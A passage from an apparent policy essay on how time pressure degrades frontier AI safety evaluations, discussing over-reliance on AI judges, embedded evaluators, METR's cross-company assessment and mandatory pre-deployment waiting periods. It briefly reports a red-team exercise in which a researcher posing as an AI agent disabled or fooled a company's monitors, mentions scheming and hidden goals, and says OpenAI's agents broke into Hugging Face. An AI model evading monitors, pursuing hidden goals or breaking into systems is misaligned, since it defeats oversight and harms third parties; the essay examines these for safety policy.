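Suppose the reviewer alone is right 80% of the time, and hurry raises $w$ from 50% to 80%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, combined accuracy rises from 85% to 88%. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, combined accuracy falls from 70% to 64%. So relying on AI under time pressure can help or harm, depending on how accurately the AI judges the model being evaluated. It will probably do the most harm when a new model behaves in ways that earlier ones didn't.

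Agreement between a person and an AI can be misleading too. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which doctors assessed the risk of repeated ear infections with AI help. When the AI confirmed a wrong decision, almost none of the doctors changed it, and these cases made up two thirds of all errors.

A team can measure this kind of over-reliance with little extra work. In another study that Rosbach and colleagues cite, researchers deliberately added false labels to a pathology task, and experts failed to reject a significant number of them. A safety team could do the same by marking some transcripts of known cheating as harmless and mixing them into its reviewers' work. Twenty transcripts, at five minutes each, would add less than two hours of reading. If the reviewers caught 15, their catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. This estimate is rough, but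 it would show whether reviewers were approving the AI's verdicts without reading the transcripts.

Anthropic's case is harder because staff who were short of time used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it. Using a different model would remove the conflict of interest, but an older model might be worse at debugging, and hurried staff could trust it just as much.

### Doing the work before the model arrives

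Preparing early can save more time than adding staff. In the earlier example, ten testers with a four-day window spent three days on fixed steps and finished only half the tests. If they can complete two days of those steps before the model arrives, they have three days for testing and can finish every test with a day to spare.

Starting early helps most with the tasks that suffer most when time is short. An evaluator can recruit people for an uplift trial, or build a realistic scenario for an alignment assessment, while the model is still in training. Testers can also try the scenario on an older model to find out which details reveal that it is a test.

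Testers first need some idea of what the new model will be able to do. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for better forecasts of a model's abilities before training, and for testing dangerous abilities earlier. Its main reason is that a model can do harm while only its developer is using it, or if someone steals it, so a test just before release comes too late for some dangers. A good forecast would also help testers decide which tests to build.

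AISI suggests testing a model whenever its risk may have risen, such as when it beats the previous best on general benchmarks during training. After release, it could be tested again when the developer connects it to web search or when outside researchers find a new way to get better performance from it. Spreading tests out would make evaluation depend less on the final week before release.

But early results may not hold for the released model, so testers still need some time at the end, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.5's repaired safeguards. Preparation is also wasted if the forecast is wrong, and a test that exists for months has longer to leak into a model's training data.

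### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators embedded in a company can follow a model from the start instead of waiting for a checkpoint. Apollo argued for this arrangement in 2026 and is trying it at OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has also begun working with embedded evaluators. He includes them among five principles for future AI laws.

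There is little evidence so far on how well this works, but one early case is encouraging. A METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic, with access to its internal systems, and played the part of an AI agent trying to get past the company's monitoring. METR reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes. An outsider who could only send messages to a model could not have run this test, no matter how much time they had.

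Apollo Research also wants outsiders to assess how developers train their models. An independent reviewer could examine sensitive details and publish only the conclusion, keeping the developer's methods private. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn. But it argues that understanding how models come to pursue hidden goals, known as scheming, takes different skills from building models. An evaluator could develop those skills if several developers agreed to work with it.

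This arrangement takes a lot of staff time on both sides. It may also make evaluators less independent, since someone who works at a company for months depends on its goodwill and may come to share its view of what is urgent.

### Assessments that don't wait for a release

METR has tried separating assessment from release dates. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. The assessment covered each company's use of AI as a whole, instead of one new model.

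METR's assessment of four companies ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR published its report on all four on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment ended. An evaluator who has to report before a launch could rarely spend that long on writing and checking.

For judging the risk that AI agents will act against their developers' wishes, METR considers this approach much more promising than the usual assessment of one model at its release. METR's website lists a second exercise, which ran from August to October 2026.

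A regular cycle leaves gaps, however. More than four months passed between the two exercises, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during that time. Models released between assessments still need their own tests, and METR has continued to run some of these, including one of Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

METR acknowledges other weaknesses in its first attempt. A company could leave any time before it had approved any private information for the report, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. Companies could also remove private information from the report, and METR disclosed this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that its wish to stay on good terms with the companies affected how hard it pushed back. But no company had the right to approve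 the final public report, so METR had more freedom than under some of its earlier agreements with developers.

### A minimum wait before a model is used

A waiting period would set a minimum evaluation window that a company couldn't shorten to meet a launch date. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes one that applies before internal deployment. For a fixed number of calendar days, the company could use a new model only for safety testing. A legislature would initially set the wait at ten days and might raise it to as many as 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear when models work in large groups or on very long tasks.

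The ten-day wait would begin when the developer sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Even a tiny change to the weights produces a different hash, so the auditor could tell if a company tested one version and used another. Training could continue during the wait. A company that sent the hash of a new version every day would, after the first ten days, always have a version about ten days old that it could use.

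In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint. A company might need this if a harmful model were already causing damage and a newly trained one could counter it.

Several parts of the proposal remain open. The wait could start from the first checkpoint, the final one, or any version similar enough to the one the company ends up using, and someone would have to define "similar enough". The rule would cover a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. But a quick test can easily underestimate a new model's capabilities, so a developer could honestly but wrongly decide that the rule didn't apply. annawang suggests a penalty for such cases but doesn't specify it.

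If testers find a flaw on day eight and engineers retrain the model, the repaired version has a new hash, so under a strict reading of the rule it must wait another ten days. This leaves time for a retest, but it also gives the company a reason not to fix small flaws.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days before using a new model for its own AI research, and that Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days. The one-week round of safeguard testing described earlier would fit within 14 days, but the six-week uplift trial would need the longer wait.

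| Length of wait | Complete rounds of safeguard testing | Time for the six-week uplift trial? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 | No |
| 14 days | 2 | No |
| 30 days | 4 | No |
| 60 days | 8 | Yes |
| 90 days | 12 | Yes |

Hiring more attackers could make each round more thorough, as adding hurried testers did in the software experiments, but it wouldn't provide enough time for the uplift trial. A two-week wait mainly protects tests that are already fairly quick.

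Gould and Bostock estimated how much these waits would slow progress, using a model of how AI research might speed up once AI does more of it. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delays are this short because researchers can keep working with the best model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

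Gould and Bostock see this as a weakness, because Amodei hopes that slowing down could add a year or two before AI reaches critical abilities. For evaluation quality it is closer to an advantage, since testers would get two months with each new model while overall progress slowed by about four months. Both figures are rough because they depend on the assumptions of one model of AI progress. A wait that covers only research use would not help testing before a public release unless the company delayed the release too.

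### What current rules and agreements provide

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for testing most systemic risks, its term for the most serious and widespread dangers. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, describes 20 business days as often necessary for "substantially novel systems", which suggests that a minor update could need less. miclchen quotes both passages. Signing the EU code is voluntary, and the word "most" leaves room for shorter tests.

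US federal policy relies on voluntary agreements. In the White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump wrote that his administration refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order asks companies for 30 days of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy BGR, accepts that some people may disagree with the 30-day length but considers a voluntary framework "a workable starting point".

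Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so the American and European figures are nearly the same. Private evaluators still do not usually get that much time. Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released three months after Trump signed the order.

Outsiders also couldn't see the details of how the US government would test models. The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

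On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord had no deadlines at first. In December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

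The lack of a finishing date spares the auditors one source of time pressure, but a company could release a model before they report. The White House published the hiring deadline on 3 December, which left only four weeks for any company that hadn't already chosen an auditor.

### The case against waiting

Waiting delays a model's benefits as well as its risks. If a new model is better at finding security flaws or helping doctors, people go without that help during the wait. Slower drug reviews have the same disadvantage.

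It also matters which stage a company delays. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a company shouldn't delay a public release unless it also delays development and internal use. Its example is Anthropic, which had by then kept Claude Mythos from the public for four months. During such a delay, a company can use the model to help build the next one, while outsiders have little chance to discover the current model's faults. annawang's proposal avoids this objection because it restricts internal use first.

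Rivals may not wait either. Structural biologists planned to finish sooner when they expected a competitor, and an AI company that waits alone also has reason to worry about competitors. A national law would put domestic rivals under the same rule but wouldn't bind foreign ones. Amodei supports slowing down but opposes a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

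A fixed wait also doesn't guarantee thorough testing, since a company could leave a model untouched for nine days and run a few automated tests on the tenth. annawang mentions waiting until the company meets some condition instead, but if the condition is that all tests are complete, the company has a reason to choose quick ones. Requiring both a minimum wait and a list of tests agreed in advance would make both kinds of evasion harder. The list would need regular updates, though, because nobody can anticipate every test that a new kind of model will need.

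The end of the wait could become a new deadline that people rush to meet, just as FDA approvals bunched before review deadlines. Software companies see a related problem when they freeze all changes to a system after a failure. QCon San Francisco's *The Freeze Paradox* (2026), the summary of a talk by two Netflix employees, describes how a backlog of changes arrives at once when the freeze ends. The freeze also delays bug fixes and security patches. Separate waits for each checkpoint should reduce this problem, and a few days without planned work at the end would give testers time to investigate unexpected results. Similar buffer periods helped one software company meet its release dates.

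Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens when testers run out of time. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model anyway. If an unfinished test extended the wait, companies would have a strong reason to give testers early access and enough computing power. But a slow or overcautious tester could then hold up a release for weeks, so someone other than the tester and the company would need the power to end the wait.
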